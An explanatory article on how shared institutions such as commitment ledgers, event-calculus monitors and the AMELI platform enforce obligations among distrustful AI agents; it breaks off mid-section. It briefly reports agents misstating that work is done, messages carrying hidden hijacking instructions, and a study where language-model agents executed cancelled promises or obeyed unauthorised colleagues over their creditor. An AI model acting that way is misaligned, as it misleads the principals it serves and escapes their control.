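# How shared institutions enforce obligations among AI agents that do not trust one another

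## What is an enforced obligation between AI agents?

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and takes actions for someone, and since about 2023 most new agents have run on a language model. An obligation is something one agent owes another, such as a payment or a piece of work. It is enforced when a shared institution records it and can either prevent default or penalize it. Computer scientists have designed such institutions since around 2000. The subject became practical when companies began to let their agents trade with and work for other companies' agents.

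For example, on Monday a buyer's agent orders a cleaned dataset for 100 euros from a seller's agent built by a different developer. The seller's agent must deliver by Tuesday noon, and the buyer's agent must pay within 24 hours of delivery. Neither agent can inspect the other's program or instructions.

Suppose the dataset is worth 150 euros to the buyer, the price is 100, and cleaning it costs the seller 60. If both keep to the deal, the buyer gains 50 euros and the seller 40. But the seller has to deliver first, and once the file has arrived, the buyer comes out 50 euros ahead by paying and 150 ahead by not paying. A seller's agent that foresees this expects to lose its 60 euros, so it does better to decline the order. If the buyer pays in advance instead, the seller keeps all 100 euros by doing nothing and only 40 by doing the work. Either way, the two sides forgo a joint gain of 90 euros.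 The buyer can't undo the exchange by sending the file back, because it can keep a copy.

A promise does not change any of these figures. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call this a commitment problem, meaning an inability to make credible promises or threats, and distinguish it from a lack of information. Their standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. Both players know everything about the game, so more talk does not help them. A conditional promise that the promiser cannot break would help, such as one that makes the buyer pay if, and only if, the file arrives.

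A seller cannot check from outside whether a language-model agent will pay simply because it agreed to, though perhaps many would. The company behind an honest agent can also empty its account. An agent can breach an agreement without bad intent, too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, points out that language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and misstate their confidence. A seller's agent can report a dataset as clean when half the duplicates are still in it, even if no one meant to cheat.

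### The parties, the rules and who distrusts whom

Reid and colleagues define an agent as a system that works in a loop. A language model plans a step, surrounding software carries it out, and the model receives the result and plans again. Because of this loop, nobody can predict exactly what the agent will do. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here the company that wants the data or the one that sells it. The *developer* is the company that built the agent or its underlying model, and may be a different company from the principal.

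The order creates two obligations. The seller's agent must deliver the dataset by Tuesday noon, and the buyer's agent must pay 100 euros, but only once the dataset has arrived. A *norm* is a general rule that creates such obligations, such as a marketplace's rule that whoever accepts a delivery must pay within a day. Dafoe and colleagues use the word for informal rules that a group upholds through social reward and punishment, whereas engineers who build agent systems usually mean an explicit rule that a machine can check.

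An *institution* is a shared set of norms together with the machinery that records, checks and enforces them. Economists use the word only for the rules, but people often extend it to the body that guarantees them, and Noriega's *Regulating Virtual Interactions* knowingly adopts this looser usage. The *operator* is whoever runs the machinery, which in the example is the company that owns the marketplace. If the two agents met on the open web instead, there might be no operator. Reid and colleagues treat that case as a separate tier of deployment, in which each side must verify the other or do without trust. Where several organisations accept one framework, the framework mediates trust between them.

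The word "trust" hides how many separate relations the order involves.

| Who | May distrust | What could go wrong with the dataset order |
|---|---|---|
| The two agents | Each other | The file or the payment never comes; a message carries hidden instructions meant to hijack its recipient |
| The two principals | Each other | The seller's company shuts its agent down after taking money; the buyer's company empties the account |
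| Each principal | Its own agent and that agent's developer | The agent overspends, or accepts a price that a better model would have refused |
| The two developers | Each other | One of them changes its model on Monday night; one of them shuts out the other's agents |
| Agents, principals and developers | The operator | The operator alters the log, leaks the data or favours one side |
| The operator | The agents | An agent registers under a false name, or returns under a new one after expulsion |

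There is experimental evidence that people have reason to distrust their own agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded employees' belongings on their behalf, and in some parallel runs the company gave part of the group a weaker model without telling them. The stronger model sold a broken folding bike for 65 dollars, while the weaker one sold the same bike for 38. In a survey afterwards, people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. An institution of the kind described here would have enforced the 38-dollar sale just as firmly as the other, because it secures whatever bargain the agents struck.

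Developers in conflict can exclude each other's agents. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent from its retail site. Amazon may have feared a breach, but it may also have been protecting its large advertising business, which shopping agents could cut into. Whatever the reason, a dataset seller's agent could not trade on a marketplace if a rival controlled access and blocked it.

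The operator can even be one of the two parties. Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) and Microsoft had their agents negotiate a trade in US Treasury securities inside a control layer that BNY had set up, according to The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*. BNY decided what the agents could do and whom they could deal with. People approved the trade before it went through, so Microsoft did not have to rely on BNY's control layer alone. In the dataset example no person is watching, so the two companies would have more reason to ask who checks the operator.

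### Prevention and sanction

An institution can act before a breach or after one. *Prevention*, which the research literature calls regimentation, makes the forbidden action impossible. For example, when the seller's agent accepts the order, the marketplace can lock 100 euros in the buyer's account so that the buyer's agent cannot spend the money elsewhere. A *sanction* is a penalty that the institution imposes after it detects a breach. The seller's agent might deposit 20 euros when it takes the order and lose the money if it doesn't deliver the file by Tuesday noon. Dafoe and colleagues describe prevention as a "hard" pruning of the available actions and sanctions as a "soft" change to the incentives.

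Prevention works well for prohibitions but badly when the debtor has to do something, because locking an account does not get a dataset cleaned. The exception is an act that the operator can perform in the debtor's place, such as handing over money it already holds. In the example, the marketplace can guarantee the payment but has to rely on a sanction for the dataset.

Whether a sanction deters depends on its size and the chance of detection. If the marketplace did not lock the money, the buyer would gain 100 euros by not paying, so a fine would deter it only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeded 100 euros. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to be more than 200 euros. The seller's deposit can be much smaller. With the price locked, the seller earns 40 euros by delivering and loses its 20-euro deposit by failing to, so it would gain from abandoning the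 order only if a rival order offered a profit above 60 euros.

Ghoroghi (2026) writes in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* that sanctions work only to the extent that agents value what the institution controls. An agent that will never trade on a marketplace again has no reason to care about being expelled from it. For agents that control heating or traffic, Ghoroghi therefore prefers a check that blocks any command that breaks the rules before it reaches the equipment. He concedes that such a check can be wrong and needs auditing.

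Retailers and payment companies already use both methods. Walmart announced on 21 October 2026 that customers would be able to set a spending limit for an agent, such as 50, 100 or 200 dollars, and that it would block agents that broke its terms, according to Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy w USA*. In June 2026, Mastercard introduced a product that lets a business set limits for its agent and enforces them when the agent pays, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*. These limits mainly protect a principal from its own agent. They would stop the buyer's agent from paying 1,000 euros for the dataset, but would not protect the buyer from a seller that takes 100 euros and sends an empty file.

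That second problem is harder because a payment is easier to verify than a service. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) points out that a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, can prove that funds moved but not that anyone did the work. The paper also distinguishes proof that a task ran from proof that the result meets the agreed terms. A log may show that a cleaning script ran for two hours even though all the duplicates are still there. Marketplaces for agents do not necessarily check either. Agentverse, for example, has a payment protocol and star ratings but no mechanism to enforce service guarantees, as *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) notes.

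### Why ordinary contracts do not carry over directly

Companies run by people place orders like this one every day without a special enforcement system. If the buyer refuses to pay, the seller can sue, and a court can seize the buyer's assets. Other sellers may also hear about the refusal and ask for cash in advance. These pressures only work on a debtor that lasts, owns something and can be sued.

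An AI agent generally has no legal personality, so it cannot own property or be sued in its own name, and the money in its digital wallet belongs to somebody else. Reid and colleagues note that agents have transient identities and are not subject to deterrents such as dismissal or liability. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which argues for building agent commerce on blockchains, claims that an agent cannot be shamed, imprisoned or meaningfully fined. It concludes that the only way to enforce an agent's obligations is through a smart contract, a program that moves money when coded conditions hold.

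That conclusion goes too far, because the buyer's agent acts for a company with a bank account and an address, and a court can reach that company. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* favours the same technology but argues that smart contracts cannot entirely take over legal responsibility. It lists users, agent developers, model providers and deployment platforms among those who may be held responsible. It is unsettled which of them would be liable. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

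Still, a lawsuit is a poor remedy for a missing dataset. Few companies would go to court in another country over 100 euros, and the seller's agent could make hundreds of similar deals before a lawyer read the first complaint. An institution can provide faster remedies. It can require a deposit, which replaces the assets a court would seize. It can also give the agent a lasting identifier tied to its principal, so that the agent builds a reputation. Dafoe and colleagues compare reputation to collateral because its owner can lose it. Reputation would not work as collateral if the seller could register a new agent for free after failing to deliver.

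The effect of a lost deposit on the agent's behaviour is less clear. A human trader who loses 20 euros will usually try to avoid losing them again. A language-model agent will act differently only if its instructions, records or training reflect the possible loss, or if the company it acts for notices the loss and replaces the agent. The sanction may therefore have to change the company's behaviour rather than the agent's.

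### From the fish auction to agent payments

The first electronic institutions copied a fish market. In Spanish fishing ports, Noriega explains, boats sell their catch through an auction house. The house labels each box of fish and calls out falling prices until someone says "mine". It accepts bids only from buyers with enough credit, takes their money before the fish leaves the building, and pays the boat. Noriega's institute in Barcelona turned the auction in the port of Blanes into software called Fishmarket, then generalised it into a framework for electronic institutions, with a platform called AMELI to run them. Outside agents, whoever had built them, could act only by sending messages, and the institution attached a component to each agent that blocked any message the rules did not allow.

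Those early designs relied almost entirely on prevention, and Noriega describes sanctions as an extension still under development. A fish auction can be that strict because the house controls both the fish and the money before it completes a sale, whereas in the dataset order nobody has the goods on Monday.

Researchers also defined common languages in which agents from different makers could make requests and promises, but few companies adopted them. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) described industrial use of agent-programming tools as still in its infancy, and found that FIPA, the main effort to standardise communication between agents, had received little recent attention.

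Interest in the idea returned with language models, and large companies rebuilt the connections between agents. Google published one protocol that lets agents from any vendor communicate and another that lets them pay, and OpenAI released its own commerce protocol. In *AI shops, so you don’t drop* (McConnon), an IBM manager asks whether a purchase would count as fraud if ChatGPT made it and the customer disputed it.

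Trade between agents then began on a small scale. In the main run of *Project Deal*, 69 agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. But every agent was a Claude model, and the people they represented were colleagues who met to hand over the goods, so the experiment tested bargaining and hardly tested default. Default was already being discussed by then. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, reproduces a post of 7 February 2026 about what happens when Agent A pays Agent B and Agent B never delivers. The post also advertises an escrow protocol, in which a third party holds the money until the work is done. Because it is an advertisement, it is weak evidence that the protocol works.

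At an event in Abu Dhabi in October 2026, agents bought coffee and paid one another for services without human approval, using a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Their transactions totalled a little over 1,000 dollars, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026). The established companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 were more cautious. They rarely connected agents to one another deliberately, and they tightly limited the agents that dealt with outsiders. Medianews reports that when OpenAI opened its ChatGPT Wallet to a limited group of American subscribers on 13 November, users still had to confirm every purchase.

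## How does an institution keep track of who owes what?

An institution keeps a record of each obligation and updates it when something relevant happens. Researchers who study multi-agent systems call such an obligation a *social commitment*. The record lists a debtor, a creditor, the result the debtor promised and, often, a condition that must be met first. The records for the two obligations in the dataset order look like this.

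| | Debtor | Creditor | Condition | Promised result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | None | The cleaned dataset arrives by Tuesday noon |
| Payment | Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | The dataset arrives by Tuesday noon | 100 euros arrive within 24 hours of delivery |

In *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012) write a conditional commitment as CC(X, Y, Q, P), meaning debtor X will owe creditor Y the result P once Q holds. When Q comes true, a plain debt C(X, Y, P) replaces the conditional commitment.

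Artificial intelligence researchers first used "commitment" to mean a single agent's persistence in a plan it had chosen. Munindar Singh distinguished this psychological commitment from a social commitment, which one party owes another. Colleagues resisted the idea, though Cristiano Castelfranchi supported it early on. Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti later defined agents' messages by their effect on commitments, so that accepting an order means taking on an obligation.

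Outsiders can check an agent's commitments because these are public, unlike its intentions. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) calls a system open when parties with competing interests build its agents and nobody has access to an agent's internal state. The marketplace in the example is open. It can check whether the seller's agent accepted the order on Monday and whether a file arrived by Tuesday noon, and it needs no other information about the agent. The agent owes the file even if it accepted the order in bad faith.

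Companies were slow to adopt commitments. Chesani and colleagues wrote in 2012 that commitments had yet to appear in concrete applications. They blamed notations that could not handle deadlines or amounts fixed only at run time, and a lack of dependable monitoring tools.

### The life of a commitment

Chesani and colleagues argue that in an open system, no agent should become a debtor against its will. The seller's agent therefore owes the buyer's agent a file only if it accepts the order. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the acceptance must refer to the same version of the proposal. This protects a seller who accepts while a message doubling the size of the dataset is still on its way. In a hierarchy, designers may want an order alone to create the commitment. Chesani and colleagues give the example of a father who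 orders his son to do his homework. The son is then committed without having agreed, although he can still break the commitment.

| Change | Example from the dataset order | Who may make it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The seller's agent accepts the order and now owes the file | The debtor, by its own act |
| Detach | The file arrives, so the buyer's conditional promise becomes a debt | Whoever brings about the condition |
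| Expire | No file arrives by Tuesday noon, so the promise to pay lapses | No one; time passes |
| Satisfy | The 100 euros arrive in time | The debtor, or anyone at all if the rules allow it |
| Violate | The 24 hours end without a payment | No one; time passes |
| Cancel | The buyer's agent withdraws from the debt before it falls due | Usually the debtor |
| Release | The seller's agent waives the 100 euros | The creditor, or someone the rules authorise |
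| Delegate | The buyer's parent company takes over the debt | By convention the debtor, with the new debtor's agreement |
| Assign | The seller transfers its claim to a bank | The current creditor |

Cancellation and violation both leave the seller unpaid, but an agent cancels a commitment by acting and violates it by failing to act. Chesani and colleagues permit cancellation only before the deadline, and a designer can make cancelling create a new commitment. In their example, a driver who contests a traffic fine no longer has to pay it but must give the city evidence within five days. If the marketplace let the buyer's agent cancel its debt without taking on a new commitment, the agent's promise to pay would be worthless.

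Delegation can also be abused. In the model of Chesani and colleagues, the old debtor is released completely, though they mention ways to keep it responsible. A buyer could then move its debt to a shell company with no money, unless the rules required the seller's consent. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira avoid this problem in *Institutional Reality and Norms* by making the obligation about a result rather than an action. Anyone may send the 100 euros, but the original debtor is still responsible to the institution if the money doesn't arrive.

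The institution also has to specify who decides whether the debtor has done enough. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism*, finished work discharges a commitment only when the party that asked for it verifies the evidence. Weak evidence alone does not put the debtor in breach. This is reasonable between partners, but if payment in the dataset order depended on verification, the buyer's agent could put off paying by never verifying the file.

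A commitment without a deadline can be satisfied but never violated, because the debtor always has more time. Some commitments require the debtor to keep something true rather than make it true. If the seller also promised to keep a download link working for 30 days, the seller would violate that commitment as soon as the monitor found the link dead, and could satisfy it only once the 30 days were over.

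### Computing the state from a log

A program called a monitor can work out all these states from a log of timed events. Chesani and colleagues built theirs on the *event calculus*, a logic that Bragaglia, Chesani and colleagues, in *Reactive Event Calculus for Monitoring Global Computing Applications*, trace to a 1986 proposal by Kowalski and Sergot. It distinguishes events, which happen at a moment, from *fluents*, which are facts that hold for a period. The core consists of two rules:

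```
holds_at(F, T)   ←  initiates(E, F, S)  and  S < T  and  not clipped(S, F, T)
clipped(S, F, T) ←  terminates(E, F, U)  and  S < U  and  U < T
```

A fact holds at a given time if an earlier event started it and no event in between ended it. Pressing a light switch starts the fact "the light is on" if the light was off, and ends it if the light was on. The monitor treats "the payment commitment is active" as the same kind of fact. For each change in a commitment's life cycle, a further rule specifies which event ends one state and starts the next. For example, an active commitment becomes satisfied when an event brings about the promised result within the agreed period.

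Designers do not have to write these rules afresh for each contract. *Tosca* (2017) uses a commitment language called Cupid, in which the buyer's promise would take four lines, with times in hours:

```
commitment Payment Buyer to Seller
create order
detach deliver[, order + 27]
discharge pay[, deliver + 24]
```

All three events carry the same order number, so a payment for some other dataset does not settle this debt.

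Suppose the buyer's agent orders at 9:00 on Monday, so Tuesday noon is 27 hours later. The marketplace has not locked the money, and the monitor's clock ticks once an hour. The table shows the state just after each event.

| Time | Event | Delivery | Payment, if the buyer pays on Wednesday morning | Payment, if the buyer never pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 9:00 | Buyer's agent orders | – | Conditional | Conditional |
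| Mon 10:00 | Seller's agent accepts | Active | Conditional | Conditional |
| Mon 11:00 to Tue 10:00 | None | Active | Conditional | Conditional |
| Tue 11:00 | Dataset arrives | Satisfied | Active, due Wed 11:00 | Active, due Wed 11:00 |
| Tue 12:00 to Wed 8:00 | None | Satisfied | Active | Active |
| Wed 9:00 | 100 euros arrive, or nothing happens | Satisfied | Satisfied | Active |
| Wed 10:00 to 11:00 | None | Satisfied | Satisfied | Active |
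| Wed 12:00 | Alarm | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |

The dataset's arrival on Tuesday satisfies the seller's commitment and turns the buyer's conditional promise into a debt with its own deadline.

The alarm on Wednesday is necessary because this monitor recalculates only when an event occurs. Without it, the monitor would keep listing the debt as active until another event entered the log, such as an unrelated order on Friday. If the buyer paid on Thursday, the late payment itself would trigger the violation. Chesani and colleagues therefore suggest adding an artificial event that fires one tick after the deadline.

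A monitor can wrongly report a buyer who pays in advance as a defaulter. Suppose the buyer's agent sends the money on Monday, before it owes anything. When the dataset arrives on Tuesday, the monitor opens a debt and waits for an event that makes the statement "the buyer has paid" true. The statement is already true, so no such event occurs, and on Wednesday the monitor reports a default. Chesani and colleagues point out that their model counts only results that come about after the commitment begins. They consider it easy to add a rule for earlier results, but someone has to anticipate the need for it.

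*Commitment Tracking via the Reactive Event Calculus*, an earlier paper by Chesani, Mello and colleagues, presents a tracking procedure whose answers are provably sound and irrevocable. The proof covers the reasoning from the log, not the log's accuracy. The event calculus treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so if a payment is missing from the log, the monitor has to treat it as not made.

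### When a file transfer counts as delivery

The log above contained the entry "dataset arrives", but computers observe only raw events, such as a server receiving bytes or an agent sending a message that claims it sent a file. The institution needs rules that turn these events into facts with consequences. Designers usually write such rules in a form taken from the philosopher John Searle, "X counts as Y in context C". King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, gives the example that a piece of paper with certain European Union symbols counts as money in the European Union. Artikis illustrates the same difference by comparing holding an object, which anyone can observe, with owning it, which is possible only under an institution's rules.

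Whether a message has an effect can depend on who sends it. In a protocol that Artikis specifies for sharing a resource, only an agent with no pending request has the power to make one. Anyone may send a request, but it has no effect if the sender lacks that power.

Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira apply the idea to trade. Agents may message one another freely, unlike in the institutions descended from Fishmarket, but only messages to the institution enter its record. The institution records a payment if the receiver's bank reports the transfer, or if both payer and receiver report it; the payer's claim alone is not enough. Delivery works the same way, with a tracking service in place of the bank.

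The second route is weak for the dataset order. Under the two-party rule, the buyer's agent can keep the delivery off the record by staying silent, and it gains 100 euros if it does. The rule also takes the delivery time from the receiver's message, so a buyer's agent that received the file at 11:00 could report 12:05 and make the seller appear late. An independent report from the marketplace's file server prevents both, but the two sides then have to trust the server.

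The rule also has to describe the file. If any file counts as delivery, an empty one ends the seller's obligation and makes the buyer owe payment, and the monitor will compute both results without error. A better rule might require at least 50,000 rows and no exact duplicates, which a program can test. A rule for "cleaned with reasonable care" is harder to write.

Small differences between rules can produce opposite verdicts. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's rules require a result before the deadline, while those of Chesani and colleagues also accept a result at the deadline itself. If the file is due at noon on Tuesday and arrives at exactly noon, the seller is in breach under the first set of rules and has performed under the second. Two developers could therefore each write a sensible monitor and still disagree about whether the same log shows a breach.

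Developers also use different words for the same thing. In *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021) imagine a bookshop where a transfer counts as payment. Three programmers give their agents the same goal but write it as "have a book", "get a book" and "obtenir a book". An agent can't match its goal to the shop's rule unless both use the same term. Cunha and colleagues propose that the institution publish what each status is for, so that an agent can look up which action gets it a book. A language model would probably recognize the synonyms, but it could still misjudge what the rule requires.

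### When the two sides hold different logs

So far there has been one log. If the agents trade on the open web, each keeps its own, and the two logs can differ even when both agents are honest and apply the same rules. Suppose the terms let the buyer withdraw free of charge until the dataset arrives. On Tuesday at 10:59 the buyer's agent sends a withdrawal, and in the same minute the seller's agent sends the dataset. Because the messages cross, the withdrawal comes first in the buyer's log, which means the buyer owes nothing, but the delivery comes first in the seller's log, which means the buyer owes 100 euros.

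A lost message has a similar effect. If the file never reaches the buyer, the seller's agent may wait for its money while the buyer's agent waits for the file, and on Wednesday each will think the other has defaulted.

Chopra and Singh (2009) call two agents *aligned* if, whenever the creditor infers a commitment from its log, the debtor infers it too. The definition deliberately does not require the reverse, because no one is disappointed when the debtor believes in a debt that the creditor does not expect. But if the creditor expects 100 euros and the debtor knows of no debt, the transaction breaks down.

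Their remedy defines exactly what each operation on a commitment means, specifies the message patterns that carry it out, and adds mild constraints that make agents pass on vital information. For the dataset order, such a constraint could require an agent that learns of a delivery to tell the agent that now has to pay. Chopra and Singh proved that their method keeps agents aligned even though messages take time to arrive.

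The proof relies on assumptions that may not hold in a busy market. *Generalized Commitment Alignment* objects that the 2009 method requires messages between any two agents to arrive in the order they were sent. It also objects that the method guarantees alignment only when no message is in transit, since two companies that trade all day may always have a message in transit. Its third objection is that commitments from different transactions can interfere with one another. For example, a single 100-euro payment might appear to settle two 100-euro orders.

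Constraints on passing on information help agents that want to agree, but agents that belong to rivals may not want to. A buyer's agent that can save 100 euros by claiming it never heard of a delivery has no reason to acknowledge the message, and the seller cannot easily tell whether the message was lost or the buyer's agent is denying it. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira offer a messenger service that forwards messages and certifies to the institution that they arrived. Its record settles disputes about what reached whom, but both sides must trust one more party.

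### How well language-model agents track promises

In 2026 researchers began to apply commitment tracking to agents built on language models. *GenCoord* (2026) tests agents in a simulated world and measures separately whether they make a commitment, whether the handoff passes verification and whether they fulfil the commitment. This distinguishes broken promises from promises that were never made. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with agents that promise what they cannot deliver, a problem that keeping a record of promises does not prevent.

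The most detailed results concern releasing an agent from a promise. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) placed six models in a simulated company chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks the agent to book a room once the agenda is final, and the agent promises to do so. Later, someone calls off the booking. Under the experiment's rules, only Alice, a person she named to decide, or someone authorised by the operator's policy can validly release the agent from its promise. A manager cannot do so by rank alone.

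The models failed in opposite ways. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the creditor had cancelled it. Typically it acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague, rather than the creditor, told it to. The commercial model gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. When the creditor cancelled and a colleague then told the agent to go ahead after all, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least two thirds of runs.

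Wei and colleagues then supplied the missing information piece by piece. A note naming the creditor made the agents less likely to obey the wrong person. But with three of the models it also made them more likely to carry out a cancelled promise, apparently because the note still listed the commitment as open. Only a note that also recorded the release reduced that error. This is a good reason for a ledger to store the state of a commitment along with its parties.

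In another test, the agents kept the ledger themselves. Gemma-4-12B carried out 4% of the promises that had been validly released, down from 53%. But without instructions on who may release a promise, the five models tested recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. A one-paragraph policy reduced these false entries. With the policy alone, 49% of gpt-6-luna's runs were fully correct, and adding the ledger raised this to 83%. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 percentage points, too little to rule out chance.

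These were scripted chats among colleagues at one company, and nobody stood to gain from a false entry. Between competing companies, a debtor should not keep the only record of its own debt. An institution can avoid most of these errors by accepting a release only as a formal message from the creditor's account, which ordinary software can check. The problem returns if agents bargain in free text and a language model decides which sentences to log as promises or releases.

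## How does an electronic institution control what agents can do?

An electronic institution controls agents by carrying all of their messages, so it can refuse a message before any other agent receives it and doesn't have to ask the parties afterwards what they sent. *AMELI* (2004), by Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, describes how the Barcelona platform of the same name does this. A designer draws the rules in a graphical editor called ISLANDER, and AMELI reads the finished file and enforces the rules while the agents interact.

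### What the designer specifies

Esteva and colleagues use the example of a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Traders enter a meeting room and tell a trade manager which goods they want to buy or sell. Once enough of them are interested in the same commodity, the trade manager opens a trade room, where the auction takes place.

Each room is a *scene*, a conversation with fixed rules about who may say what and when. The designer draws it as a graph whose nodes are the stages of the conversation. Each arrow is labelled with either a message template or a time limit. A template might read "a buyer demands N units at price P". When a message fits the template, AMELI stores the values of N and P so that later rules can use them. For example, the designer can add a constraint that lets buyers accept only the lowest offer. If sellers have offered copper at 17, 19 and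 20 euros, a message accepting 19 euros violates the constraint.

The designer also sets how many agents of each role a scene needs and at which stages they may enter or leave. A second graph, the *performative structure*, connects the scenes and shows which agents may move where. It always links two scenes through a transition, which can let agents choose their next scene or make them wait for one another and go on together. In the double auction, a trader becomes a buyer or a seller on its way from the meeting room to the trade room. There is only one meeting room, but several copies of the trade room can run at once.

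*Designing Institutional Multi-Agent Systems* (Sierra, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2007) explains that an institution reserves some roles for its own staff, so an outside agent that is a seller cannot make itself trade manager and run the auction in which it sells. A designer can also declare two roles incompatible, such as buyer and seller. The weaker form of this rule stops an agent from playing both roles at the same time, while the stronger form stops it from ever playing both.

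The dataset marketplace would need scenes for ordering, delivery and payment. Its designer could let the seller enter the payment scene only from the delivery scene, and leave the delivery scene only after sending a file. The seller's agent then could not demand money before it had sent a file. To change the rules later, the operator would load a new specification file. AMELI would not need to change, because it interprets whatever specification it receives.

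### How AMELI handles a message

AMELI consists of four kinds of programs.

| Component | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Institution manager | One per running institution | Admits agents and starts new scenes |
| Transition manager | One per transition | Controls how agents move between scenes |
| Scene manager | One per running scene | Checks messages against the scene's rules and keeps track of its stage |
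| Governor | One per outside agent | Passes messages between its agent and the institution, and tracks the agent's obligations |

Outside agents can communicate only with their own governors. A developer can write an agent in any programming language and with any internal design, as long as the agent can open a communication channel and use the governor's message format.

Suppose a buyer's agent wants to accept the offer of 17 euros. The message takes the following route:

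1. The agent sends its governor a request to say something in a particular scene, along with the message itself.
2. The governor replies that the request is correct, incorrect or not understood. It forwards a correct request to the scene manager.
3. The scene manager compares the message with the templates on the arrows that leave the current stage, and evaluates any constraints.
4. If the message passes, the scene manager moves the scene to its next stage, stores the new values and sends the message to the governors of the recipients.
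5. Those governors deliver it to their agents, while the sender's governor reports success.

Esteva and colleagues give an example of a message that failed at the third step. In a trade room, a buyer called BIGWire submitted a demand for 0 units at 18 euros. The demand violated a constraint in the specification, so the scene manager rejected it, and BIGWire's governor told BIGWire that the action had failed. This check would not catch every mistake. If BIGWire's owner wanted 50 units and BIGWire asked for 500, the message would fit the template and go through.

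The governor also explains why a message failed, so the agent can correct it and try again. This may matter more for language-model agents than it did for the scripted agents of 2004. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), which treats AMELI as a forerunner of institutional control over language models, cites a test of the coding agent SWE-agent. The agent performed worse after researchers removed a check that rejected invalid edits and explained the errors. This evidence is only indirect, because the test involved computer code rather than trade.

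An agent can also cause trouble by staying silent. The designer can put a time limit on a stage so that, for example, one silent buyer can't hold up a whole auction. The scene manager starts a countdown when the scene reaches that stage. If time runs out without a valid message, the manager moves the scene along the arrow for the time limit and notifies everyone through their governors.

### How accepting an offer creates a duty to pay

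The rules of a scene cover the conversation taking place in it. An agent may also owe something in a later scene, and AMELI handles this with norms, which have the general form

```
done(s1, m1) and ... and e1 and ... and not done(s2, m2)  →  obligation
```

Here `done(s1, m1)` means that someone has uttered message m1 in scene s1, and e1 is a test on the values in the messages, such as a price above 10 euros. The obligation holds when the triggering messages have been uttered, the tests succeed, and nobody has uttered the message that would discharge it.

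AMELI splits each norm into an activation rule, which adds the obligation, and a fulfilment rule, which removes it. In the double auction, accepting an offer activates the duty to pay, and paying the amount due fulfils it. The version below adds a payment room to the original example and assumes that BIGWire accepts 50 units at 17 euros from a seller called CopperCo.

```
Activation rule
  done(tradeRoom, accept(Buyer, Seller, Units, Price))
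     →  add obligation: Buyer must utter pay(Seller, Units × Price) in paymentRoom
        add a fulfilment rule with these values filled in

Fulfilment rule for BIGWire's purchase
  done(paymentRoom, pay(CopperCo, 850))
     →  remove the obligation
        remove this rule
```

The activation rule stays in place for every future purchase. AMELI creates the fulfilment rule only when someone accepts an offer, and fills in the names and the amount. A payment of 20 euros to another seller therefore does not settle BIGWire's debt of 850 euros. The messages should also carry an order number so that one payment cannot settle two identical purchases.

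Each governor applies these rules to its own agent, using only the messages that agent has sent or received. It notifies the agent whenever an obligation begins or ends, and the agent can ask for a list of its open obligations at any time. A language-model agent would therefore not need to keep the list itself, which the models tested by Wei and colleagues did badly without clear instructions.

### What filtering leaves undone

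AMELI stores an obligation as an agent, the message it must send and the scene in which it must send it. BIGWire can therefore meet its obligation to pay by sending a "pay" message in the correct scene. If nothing connects that message to a bank account, BIGWire can clear its debt without transferring any money.

d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues defend this reliance on messages in *Communicating Open Systems* (2012), a later formal account of electronic institutions. They compare it to correspondence chess, where a player makes a move by communicating it, whether by post, email or homing pigeon. In their auction, the auctioneer's declaration that a box of fish is sold triggers the transfer from the buyer's account to the auction house. The message works as a payment there because the institution can move the money. Delivery of a dataset is even simpler in one respect, because the file can travel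 inside the message, though its contents still need testing.

The 2004 design also has no way to deal with a buyer that doesn't pay. The governor adds an obligation and removes it after the right message, but Esteva and colleagues describe no penalty if that message never comes. Their norms have no explicit deadline either, so a debt never counts as violated. Later writers sometimes credit AMELI with more than the 2004 paper supports. For example, *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposed governance framework for advanced AI, describes it as applying sanctions for violations.

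An agent in debt may even be able to leave the institution. Esteva and colleagues let an agent exit once it is no longer in any scene or transition, and they do not mention open obligations as an obstacle. A designer could prevent this by letting a buyer leave the payment room only after it has paid. But the seller would still go unpaid if the buyer's agent stayed there forever or the buyer's company switched it off.

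Filtering can only prevent actions, such as a buyer's bid after the auction has closed, so it cannot make a seller who does nothing deliver.

### A controller beside each agent

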